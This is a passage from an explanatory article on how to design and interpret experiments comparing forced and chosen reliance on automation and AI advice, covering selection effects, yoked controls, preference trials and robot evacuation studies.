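The experiment is too small to show that control leaves trust unchanged. Berretta and colleagues recruited 31 people but excluded four who failed a check on whether they had noticed how the robot's speed was controlled, and the group with the self-adjusting robot had only six people. The speed comparison is also unfair, as Berretta and colleagues point out, because the fixed robot's speed was capped at 65%. The self-adjusting robot was fastest, averaging 320 seconds per gearbox against 446 for the fixed one.

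### Advice on request

With advice, the equivalent of forced exposure is a recommendation that appears whether or not the person wants it. An experiment published in 2021 compared this with several ways of holding the advice back. Its 199 participants saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. An AI that recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time suggested replacements. In the standard versions, its suggestion was there from the start. In the others, people could see it only after clicking a button, giving their own answer or waiting 30 seconds.

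Holding back the AI's advice made people less likely to copy its mistakes. When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, people chose that ingredient 64% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately and 48% of the time if they did not. They chose the right ingredient 8% and 27% of the time, respectively, compared with 49% for people without any AI. Across all the questions, people performed about equally well with the two kinds of design.

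Participants' agreement with the statement that they trusted the AI's suggestions averaged 3.91 out of 5 with immediate advice and 3.72 with delayed or requested advice, which was not a significant difference. Trust therefore fell sizeably if measured by copying, but little or not at all if measured by ratings. The figures combine three designs, which did not differ significantly from one another, so the effect of the request button alone can't be determined from them.

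Lu, Wang and Yin's *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) tested a choice of this kind separately. Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and always saw an AI's answer. In the first two experiments, with 428 and 516 people, some participants also saw a second opinion on every review. They followed the AI's wrong answers less often than participants who saw only the AI's answer, but also rejected its right answers more often, so their accuracy was not significantly different. It made no difference whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or another AI.

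In the third experiment, 336 participants could ask for a second opinion. As a group, they behaved much like people who always saw one, except that they did not take longer to decide. Participants who asked at least once followed fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, but only if the second opinions usually agreed with the AI.

This better result could partly be a selection effect, because the people who ask are probably not typical. Suppose that half of the participants are careful and follow wrong AI answers 30% of the time, while the rest follow them 50% of the time. If only careful people ask for a second opinion, and the opinion has no effect, those who ask will still follow wrong answers 30% of the time, compared with 40% in an unselected control group. Lu and colleagues guarded against this by comparing the people who asked with similar people from the control group,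 but carefulness is hard to match, so some of the selection effect may remain.

Whether a request indicates trust depends on what the person asks for. Someone who clicks to see an AI's suggestion expects to learn something from it, which suggests some trust in the AI or little confidence in their own answer. Someone who already has the AI's answer and asks for another opinion probably doubts the first. Checking the AI's sources is more like asking for another opinion. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI help with fact-checking, people who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its recommendation (r = 0.425) and made less use of the underlying evidence (r = −0.29). One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

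These correlations account for only about 18% of the variation in following advice and 8% of the variation in using evidence. The link with following advice is stronger than the average correlation of about 0.15 in Patton's review of earlier experiments. A count of clicks would mix the two meanings unless the researcher recorded what each click opened.

Advice on request can also lead to selective feedback, because a person who never clicks never finds out whether the advice was good.

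### Results across the experiments

The table lists what each experiment varied and what its results can show about trust. It identifies the two plant experiments and the meal experiment by subject.

| Experiment | Contrast | Measure closest to trust | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vogl and colleagues, 24 aviators | Handover suggested or imposed | Questionnaire, time in use, gaze | Less looking at one automated task of four when suggested; ratings and use about the same |
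| Clamann, 40 people | Automation suggested or ordered | None (performance and workload) | Better performance when suggested |
| Simulated plant, 60 people | Free, prompted or compulsory choice of level | Level of automation chosen | More automation in noise; slight advantage for compulsory choice |
| Simulated plant, 36 people | Operator or system changes the level | Self-confidence | Higher when the operator decides |
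| Berretta and colleagues, 27 people | Robot's speed fixed, automatic or set by the participant | Questionnaire before and after | Trust rose over time; no significant difference between groups |
| Meal choices, 199 people | AI advice at once, or after a click, an answer or a wait | One rating | Similar trust; fewer AI errors copied when advice came later |
| Lu and colleagues, 336 people in the third experiment | Second opinion never shown or available on request | None (reliance on the AI) | Fewer AI errors followed; people who asked did not reject more right answers in some cases |

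The most consistent result is that trust ratings differed little with who was in control. They did not differ significantly between conditions for the aviators, the gearbox assemblers or the people choosing meals. The differences were small and had no common cause, so they don't suggest that compulsion consistently lowers trust. However, the aviator and gearbox experiments were too small to detect a modest effect, and the meal experiment withheld advice for a time but forced nobody to follow it.

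Behaviour changed more often than ratings did. Aviators looked at the fuel less, people copied fewer of the AI's mistakes, and operators chose more automation in noisy conditions. Each change could have had a cause other than trust, such as uncertainty about who was in control, more time to think, or a harder working environment.

People who could decide for themselves also felt more autonomous or more confident in both the gearbox and the plant experiments. The performance results are less consistent. Performance was better with suggested than with imposed automation in air traffic control and on the aviators' radio task, but in the plant experiment with 36 people, operators who controlled the automation had no clear advantage.

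## Errors of interpretation and study designs that avoid them

Most experiments that compared imposed with chosen automation varied more than who was in control, and researchers can easily mistake the effects of the other differences for a change in trust. Study design can prevent most of these mistakes, though some remedies rest on assumptions of their own.

### Losing track of the people who quit

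Suppose ten operators rate their trust in a tracking aid from 1 to 7. Five answer 6 and five answer 3, so the mean is 4.5. A month later, the five who answered 3 have stopped using the aid. A researcher who now surveys only its users gets a mean of 6, although no one's rating has changed. The rise of 1.5 points is a selection effect, a difference caused by who is in the group.

The same mistake can make compulsion look harmful. If ten other operators with the same opinions have to use the aid, all ten are still using it a month later, and their mean trust is still 4.5. Comparing them with the voluntary users would suggest that compulsion had lowered trust by 1.5 points.

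Users and non-users differ in real workplaces too. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba in which customer service agents got an assistant that suggested replies. The agents who used it more had spent less time in the job, and before the experiment they had handled fewer chats at once, taken longer over them and received lower ratings from customers. Comparing heavy and light users would therefore link the assistant to poor service even if it had no effect.

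The usual remedy is to compare the groups as they were randomly assigned, whatever people then did. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a hospital gave a random group of patients free access to a chatbot before their consultation. They used it before 998 of 5,828 visits (17.1%), and younger patients, men, employed people and first-time visitors were more likely to do so. The researchers therefore compared all the patients given access with all those not given it. In a study of trust, this means also questioning the five operators who quit.

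Such a comparison measures the effect of offering the chatbot, which will be small if few people accept. To estimate the effect of using it, researchers can divide the effect of the offer by the difference in use. If patients with access trusted the chatbot 0.10 points more on average (an invented figure), and access raised use by 17 percentage points, the effect on those who used it would be 0.10/0.17, about 0.6 points. The division is valid only if the offer changes trust through use alone, which is doubtful here because a hospital's recommendation may raise a patient's trust even if the patient never opens the chatbot.

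Selection can also happen before a study begins. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) tried to measure how much AI speeds up software developers by having them do some tasks without it. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR estimated that AI cut working time by 18% for developers who had been in its earlier study and by 4% for new recruits, but both estimates were compatible with no saving. METR thinks the saving could be much higher among the developers and tasks missing from the data.

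Enthusiasts may avoid a study of forced reliance because they might have to work by hand, and sceptics because they might have to use the aid. *A novel preference-informed complementary trial (PICT) design* describes the same problem in medicine, where patients with strong preferences may refuse random allocation, drop out or switch treatments. If three of the five doubters leave the forced group, the mean trust of the remaining seven operators is 5.1, and forced use appears to have raised trust from 4.5. Researchers should therefore collect trust ratings before assigning anyone to a condition, and report how many people left each one.

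### Giving free and forced users the same experience

Even if everyone stays, forced users usually see more of the automation than free users do, and this exposure can change later behaviour. In one experiment in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), some participants had to prompt an AI during a first phase of easy or difficult tasks, while others had to work alone. On the last two tasks, everyone could choose. Participants who had to use the AI at first chose it more often than a control group did, whether their first tasks had been easy or difficult. Those who had to work alone did not clearly choose it less often than the control group.

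If forced users complete 40 trials with an aid and free users complete 12, the groups differ in practice as well as in freedom to choose. Researchers can equalise exposure with a yoked control, in which they pair each forced user with a free user and copy the free user's schedule. If the free user uses the aid on trials 1 to 6, 10, and 15 to 20, the forced user must use it on the same 13 trials, with the same targets and the same aid failures.

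Both people then see the same evidence about the aid, so a difference in their trust cannot come from the number of successes and failures they saw. Repeating the failures exactly is easy in software. For example, *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) used a shared random seed, so everyone in a group met the same agents doing the same things in the same order.

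The copied schedule still suits the operator who chose it better than the partner who must follow it. A free operator may switch on the aid when the warning display gets busy, while the partner receives it at a moment when they are coping well. The aid then helps the partner less, which may lower the partner's trust in it. A third group could use the aid for the same number of trials at random times. If this group trusts the aid as much as the partners do, timing probably matters little.

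Some free users never use the aid, so their partners never use it either. Dropping these pairs would bring back the selection effect, because the only free users left would be those willing to try the aid. It is better to keep the pairs and report how many there were. Showing all participants the aid's results on every trial would equalise the information they receive but not their practice with the aid.

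### A choice that exists only on paper

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette, Wenchen Li and colleagues staged a fire to see whether people would follow a robot that had already made mistakes. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), 42 volunteers, most of them students, followed a machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. For some, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled it twice. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

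While the volunteers sat behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit in red. The robot pointed towards an exit at the back of the building instead of the doorway they had come in through, which was marked with exit signs.

In the main experiment, all 26 participants followed the robot, though it had just guided half of them badly. Robinette told R&D World (2016) that, including the smaller follow-up tests, 37 of the 42 participants followed it, two waited beside it for further instructions and three left by the marked exit. Some followed it even when it directed them to a dark room blocked by furniture.

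The researchers interpret this as overtrust. If they are right, people in an emergency give little weight to a robot's earlier mistakes. But the same result would also be expected if people had no choice, because those who had seen the robot fail behaved like those who had not.

The volunteers could have walked back to the marked exit, but they may not have felt free to do so. The hallway they had used was full of smoke, and the researchers had asked them at the start to follow the robot and had not withdrawn the request. The researchers suggest that the robot became an "authority figure" under the time pressure of an emergency, and people can obey an authority without expecting it to be right. Some volunteers may also have guessed that the fire was not real, in which case they would have seen no danger in following a bad robot.

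None of these explanations excludes trust. Someone with seconds to decide may well have thought that a machine built for evacuations knew more than they did. Asking people whether they noticed the other exit and whether they thought they were allowed to use it would help separate the explanations. In Robinette and colleagues' online maze, participants were asked outright whether they wanted the robot, and only about half of those it had failed in the emergency chose it again. The two studies differed in many other ways, so the explicit question may not be the reason for the difference in reliance.

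A later simulation made the alternative to following the robot hard to miss. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) had a robot lead people to a meeting room by a roundabout route. When an emergency began, the robot pointed towards one exit while a crowd of animated figures ran towards another that was equally far away. The robot either displayed no message or invited people to follow it, in some cases with a reason.

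| The robot's message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Invitation only | 22% |
| Invitation, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| Invitation, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| Invitation, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

When the robot displayed no message, 78% of people followed the crowd. The robot had performed equally badly for everyone, yet the share that followed it ranged from 12% to 44% depending on the wording of its message. A message identifying it as an emergency robot gave people no new evidence that it could find an exit, but significantly more of them followed it than when it displayed nothing.

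The 12% figure is not a clean measure of trust either, because a running crowd also puts pressure on people. The group that saw no message also came from an earlier experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned between it and the other groups. Nayyar and colleagues warn that people may behave very differently in a real evacuation. Still, the range shows how much the rate of following a robot can change while the robot's competence stays the same.

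Researchers can check that participants have a real choice by letting them practise the alternative to the automation before the task and asking them afterwards whether they thought they could take it. They can also include a condition in which the automation is obviously useless. If most participants still use it, the task probably cannot detect ordinary distrust, and researchers should change the task before interpreting any other results.

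### Defaults, pretend stakes and use rates near the limits

A use rate can include people who kept the default setting without really choosing it. Researchers can measure the default's effect by starting half of the participants with the aid on and half with it off. Suppose 85% use the aid when it starts on and 45% when it starts off. If nobody reacts against the default, about 45% would use the aid either way, 15% would refuse it either way, and 40% would keep whichever setting they started with. The use rate is evidence about trust only for the first two groups.

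The stakes in a study can also be unreal. Kohn and colleagues report that researchers have introduced risk through performance bonuses, which participants can actually lose, and through the threat of a simulated attack on a convoy, which can't hurt anyone. Nayyar and colleagues paid every participant a flat $3 whether or not they escaped. About 96% said they had been motivated to leave the building, but they faced no penalty for saying so if it was untrue.

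Paying participants for results is a better way to create vulnerability, though the maze experiments suggested that a small bonus may not be enough. Researchers can test whether participants take the stakes seriously by varying them. If losing a target costs one group ten times as much as another, and both groups use and check the aid equally often, participants may not be treating the loss as real.

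Use rates close to 0% or 100% are also uninformative, because they can change very little even when trust does. In the illustrative rule for reliance, with a sensitivity of 10, the effect of a 0.1 fall in trust depends on the starting value of trust minus self-confidence minus cost. If that value is 0.05, use falls from 62% to 38%. If it is 0.5, use falls only from 99.3% to 98.2%, which a study of ordinary size would miss.

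A mean use rate can hide people whose use cannot fall or rise any further. In the Alibaba experiment, 17.9% of the agents with access never used the assistant and 6.2% used it in every chat, so a loss of trust could not have lowered the first group's use rate, and a gain could not have raised the second's. The researchers also recorded whether agents sent a suggestion unchanged or edited it first, which can still vary among people who use the assistant every time.

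A small pilot study helps researchers avoid reliance rates near 0% or 100%. If nearly everyone uses the aid, the researcher can make the manual task easier or charge a fee for the aid. Offering the same choice at several prices is better still, because learning that someone would pay 1 point but not 3 is more informative than a single yes. Confidence ratings add similar detail to bets on a robot.

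### Whether asking about trust changes behaviour

Most of these remedies involve asking people about trust, which could change how they behave. Someone who has just rated their trust in an aid 8 out of 10 may feel inconsistent if they then ignore it, and someone who had never thought about trust may start looking for errors.

In one test in *Adjust for Trust*, participants answered 30 science questions with two options each. For each one, they gave an answer, saw an AI's answer, made a final decision and learned which answer was right. One group then rated its trust in the AI each time, and another never did.

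| | Asked about trust | Not asked |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when it differed | 48.6% | 49.9% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 34.8% | 37.2% |
| Rejected the AI when it was right | 40.7% | 42.0% |
| Final answers correct | 61.9% | 60.2% |

The differences are small, and the researchers conclude that asking did not affect reliance. But they give no significance test, and the groups were probably small, since the other experiments on this task had 30 people per condition. People's first answers were right about 67% of the time, and the AI was right 71% of the time. With groups of 30, and if people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, each group had roughly 390 disagreements in which to switch. The 95% margin of error on the difference in switching would then be at least 7 percentage points, and wider because one person's decisions resemble each other. The results therefore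 make a large effect of asking unlikely but don't rule out a moderate one.

It also cannot show whether repeated questions change trust itself, because the researchers had no ratings from the group they did not ask. To find out, they would have to ask both groups for one rating at the end. If people who had answered 30 earlier questions gave a different rating from people answering for the first time, the earlier questions had probably affected them.

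Researchers cannot easily replace questions about trust with estimates from behaviour. *Adjust for Trust* reports five attempts to estimate people's trust from their past interactions, for example from the AI's accuracy in the last five questions. On new participants, the estimates correlated with reported trust at only 0.25 to 0.51. A practical compromise is to ask briefly and infrequently, and to question a random part of the sample only at the end. Dekarske and colleagues asked participants after each of 63 trials, but shortened a standard questionnaire to three statements.

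### Letting chance decide who may choose

Selection effects are hardest to avoid when the researcher wants to compare free with forced use, because free users are a selected group. If everyone must use the aid, the average rating mixes people who would have chosen it with people who would have refused it, whereas if everyone may choose, only those who accept the aid can rate it from experience. Gaines and Kuklinski (2011), in *Experimental Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Related to Self‐Selection*, recommend an ordinary randomised experiment with an added group whose members choose their own condition.

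This is a preference trial, a design that medical researchers also use. Researchers randomly assign people either to choose their condition or to have one imposed on them. Suppose 60% of those who can choose take the aid and later rate their trust in it at an average of 5.5 out of 7, while a second group, all required to use the aid, gives an average rating of 4.9.

A researcher might conclude that compulsion lowers trust by 0.6 points. But chance formed the groups, so about 60% of the forced users would also have chosen the aid. If those people rate it at 5.5 as well, the rest must account for the lower average:

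4.9 = 0.6 × 5.5 + 0.4 × R

R = (4.9 − 0.6 × 5.5) / 0.4 = 4.0

Here R is the average trust of forced users who would have refused the aid. These users rate the aid 1.5 points lower than the others do, a difference that could exist even if compulsion changed no one's trust.

The estimate is imprecise because dividing by 0.4 magnifies any error in the averages. With 100 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1.2, the 95% margin of error on R is about 0.8 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 3.2 to 4.8. The margin of error grows as fewer people refuse.

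The calculation also assumes that choosing has no effect of its own, so that a person who would choose the aid gives it the same rating whether they chose it or had to use it. Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues (2019), in *Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials*, point out that this assumption fails if a treatment works differently when people choose it. This is a serious limitation in research on forced reliance, because researchers often want to know whether choosing affects trust.

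Suppose that choosing the aid raises a person's rating by 0.3 points. People who would have chosen it then rate it 5.2 when they are forced to use it, and R is (4.9 − 0.6 × 5.2) / 0.4, or 4.45. If choosing adds 0.6 points, R is 4.9, the same as the rating from forced users who would have chosen the aid. The same two averages could therefore result from a large difference between the two groups and no effect of choice, or from an effect of choice and no difference between the groups.

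### Recording preferences and honouring them at random

To separate these possibilities, the researcher has to know what the forced users would have chosen. Knox and colleagues propose a design in which participants first state a preference, then are randomly assigned either to choose freely or to take a randomly assigned option. They used it in a study of political television with 3,023 American adults, where some participants chose a programme and others had to watch one assigned at random.

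For the tracking aid, the results might look like this:

| Stated preference | Trust after choosing the aid | Trust after having to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Aid (60%) | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Manual control (40%) | | 4.45 |

Everyone in the first row had the same preference and used the same aid, but only some of them had chosen it. The 0.3-point gap between the two groups is the effect of choosing, provided that both had the same exposure to the aid. Everyone in the last column had to use the aid, so the 0.75-point gap there reflects differences between people who wanted it and people who did not, together with any resentment among the latter at being made to use it. Forced users average 0.6 × 5.2 + 0.4 × 4.45 = 4.9, so half of the apparent 0.6-point drop under compulsion came from losing the choice and half from including people who did not want the aid.

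If the standard deviation is 1.2, a study would need about 250 people in each of the two cells of the first row to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.3 points. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* adds that finding no difference between chosen and assigned treatment suggests, but does not prove, that choosing has no effect.

People who say they would use the aid may not do so when given the choice, so Knox and colleagues record both the stated preference and, where participants are free to choose, the actual choice. They then calculate a range of possible effects instead of assuming that mismatches between the two do not affect the results. *A LATE-Targeting Experimental Design for Multi-Arm RCTs* (2026) notes that researchers can interpret such reports as preferences only if people answer truthfully. Participants have more reason to answer carefully if their answer makes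 them more likely to get the option they prefer.

Some participants will have no preference. Walter, Turner and colleagues (2017), in *Estimation of treatment preference effects in clinical trials*, cite a trial in which 69% of the people who could choose had no preference, and show that ignoring such people can bias the results. Suppose that 45% of operators want the aid, 30% want manual control and 25% have no preference. A researcher who leaves out those with no preference would count 45 of every 75 operators, or 60%, as wanting the aid and again get 4.0 for the refusers. If the operators with no preference rate the aid at 4.2 after having to use it, the correct figure is (4.9 − 0.45 × 5.5 − 0.25 × 4.2) / 0.3, or about 4.6.

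Overruling a preference can also affect outcomes. *Taking a chance* (Walter, Blaha and Esserman, 2023) describes the "reluctant acquiescence" of patients who receive a treatment they did not want, which may worsen their results. *Patients' preferences within randomised trials*, a review of individual patient data, found that about 57% of participants had a preference, and that those who happened to get their preferred treatment did about 0.16 standard deviations better than those who were indifferent. That would be about 0.2 points on the trust scale in the example, but these were medical outcomes, so the figure is only weak evidence of how large such effects on trust might be.

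Letting some participants choose between the aid and manual control may also make recruitment easier. If a coin toss assigns everyone, a participant with a preference has a 50% chance of getting the condition they prefer. If half of the participants may choose and a coin toss assigns the rest, the chance rises to 75%. Walter, Blaha and Esserman suggest that better odds could attract more volunteers, which would reduce the kind of selection that affected METR's trial.

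### Planning and reporting a study

A researcher who wants to infer trust from reliance could proceed as follows:

1. Write down what participants can do instead of using the automation, and what that costs them in effort, time and money. Decide whether the question is about trust or only about use.
2. Run a pilot with a good version of the automation and an obviously bad one. If use is above about 80% or below about 20% for both, change the task or the price. Ask the pilot participants whether they felt able to refuse.
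3. Before assigning anyone, record each person's general tendency to trust automation, their trust in this system, their self-confidence in the same task and whether they would prefer to use the automation.
4. Let chance decide who may choose. Keep the order of tasks and failures the same for everyone, and match the forced users' exposure to that of the free users.
5. Name one main measure of trust in advance, and choose the sample size for it. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups takes about 64 people in each, and a difference of 0.3 takes about 175.
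6. Ask everybody about trust again at set times, including people who have stopped using the automation. Leave a random subgroup unasked until the end.
7. Analyse people in the groups to which chance assigned them, then estimate the effects of use and of choice separately, stating the assumption behind each estimate.
8. Report how many people declined or left each condition, the full spread of use rates and the exact formula for each score. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers still lack agreed measures of appropriate reliance, so a name such as "reliance rate" is not enough.

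If use changed but trust ratings did not, the report should state both results and the smallest change in trust the study could have detected.
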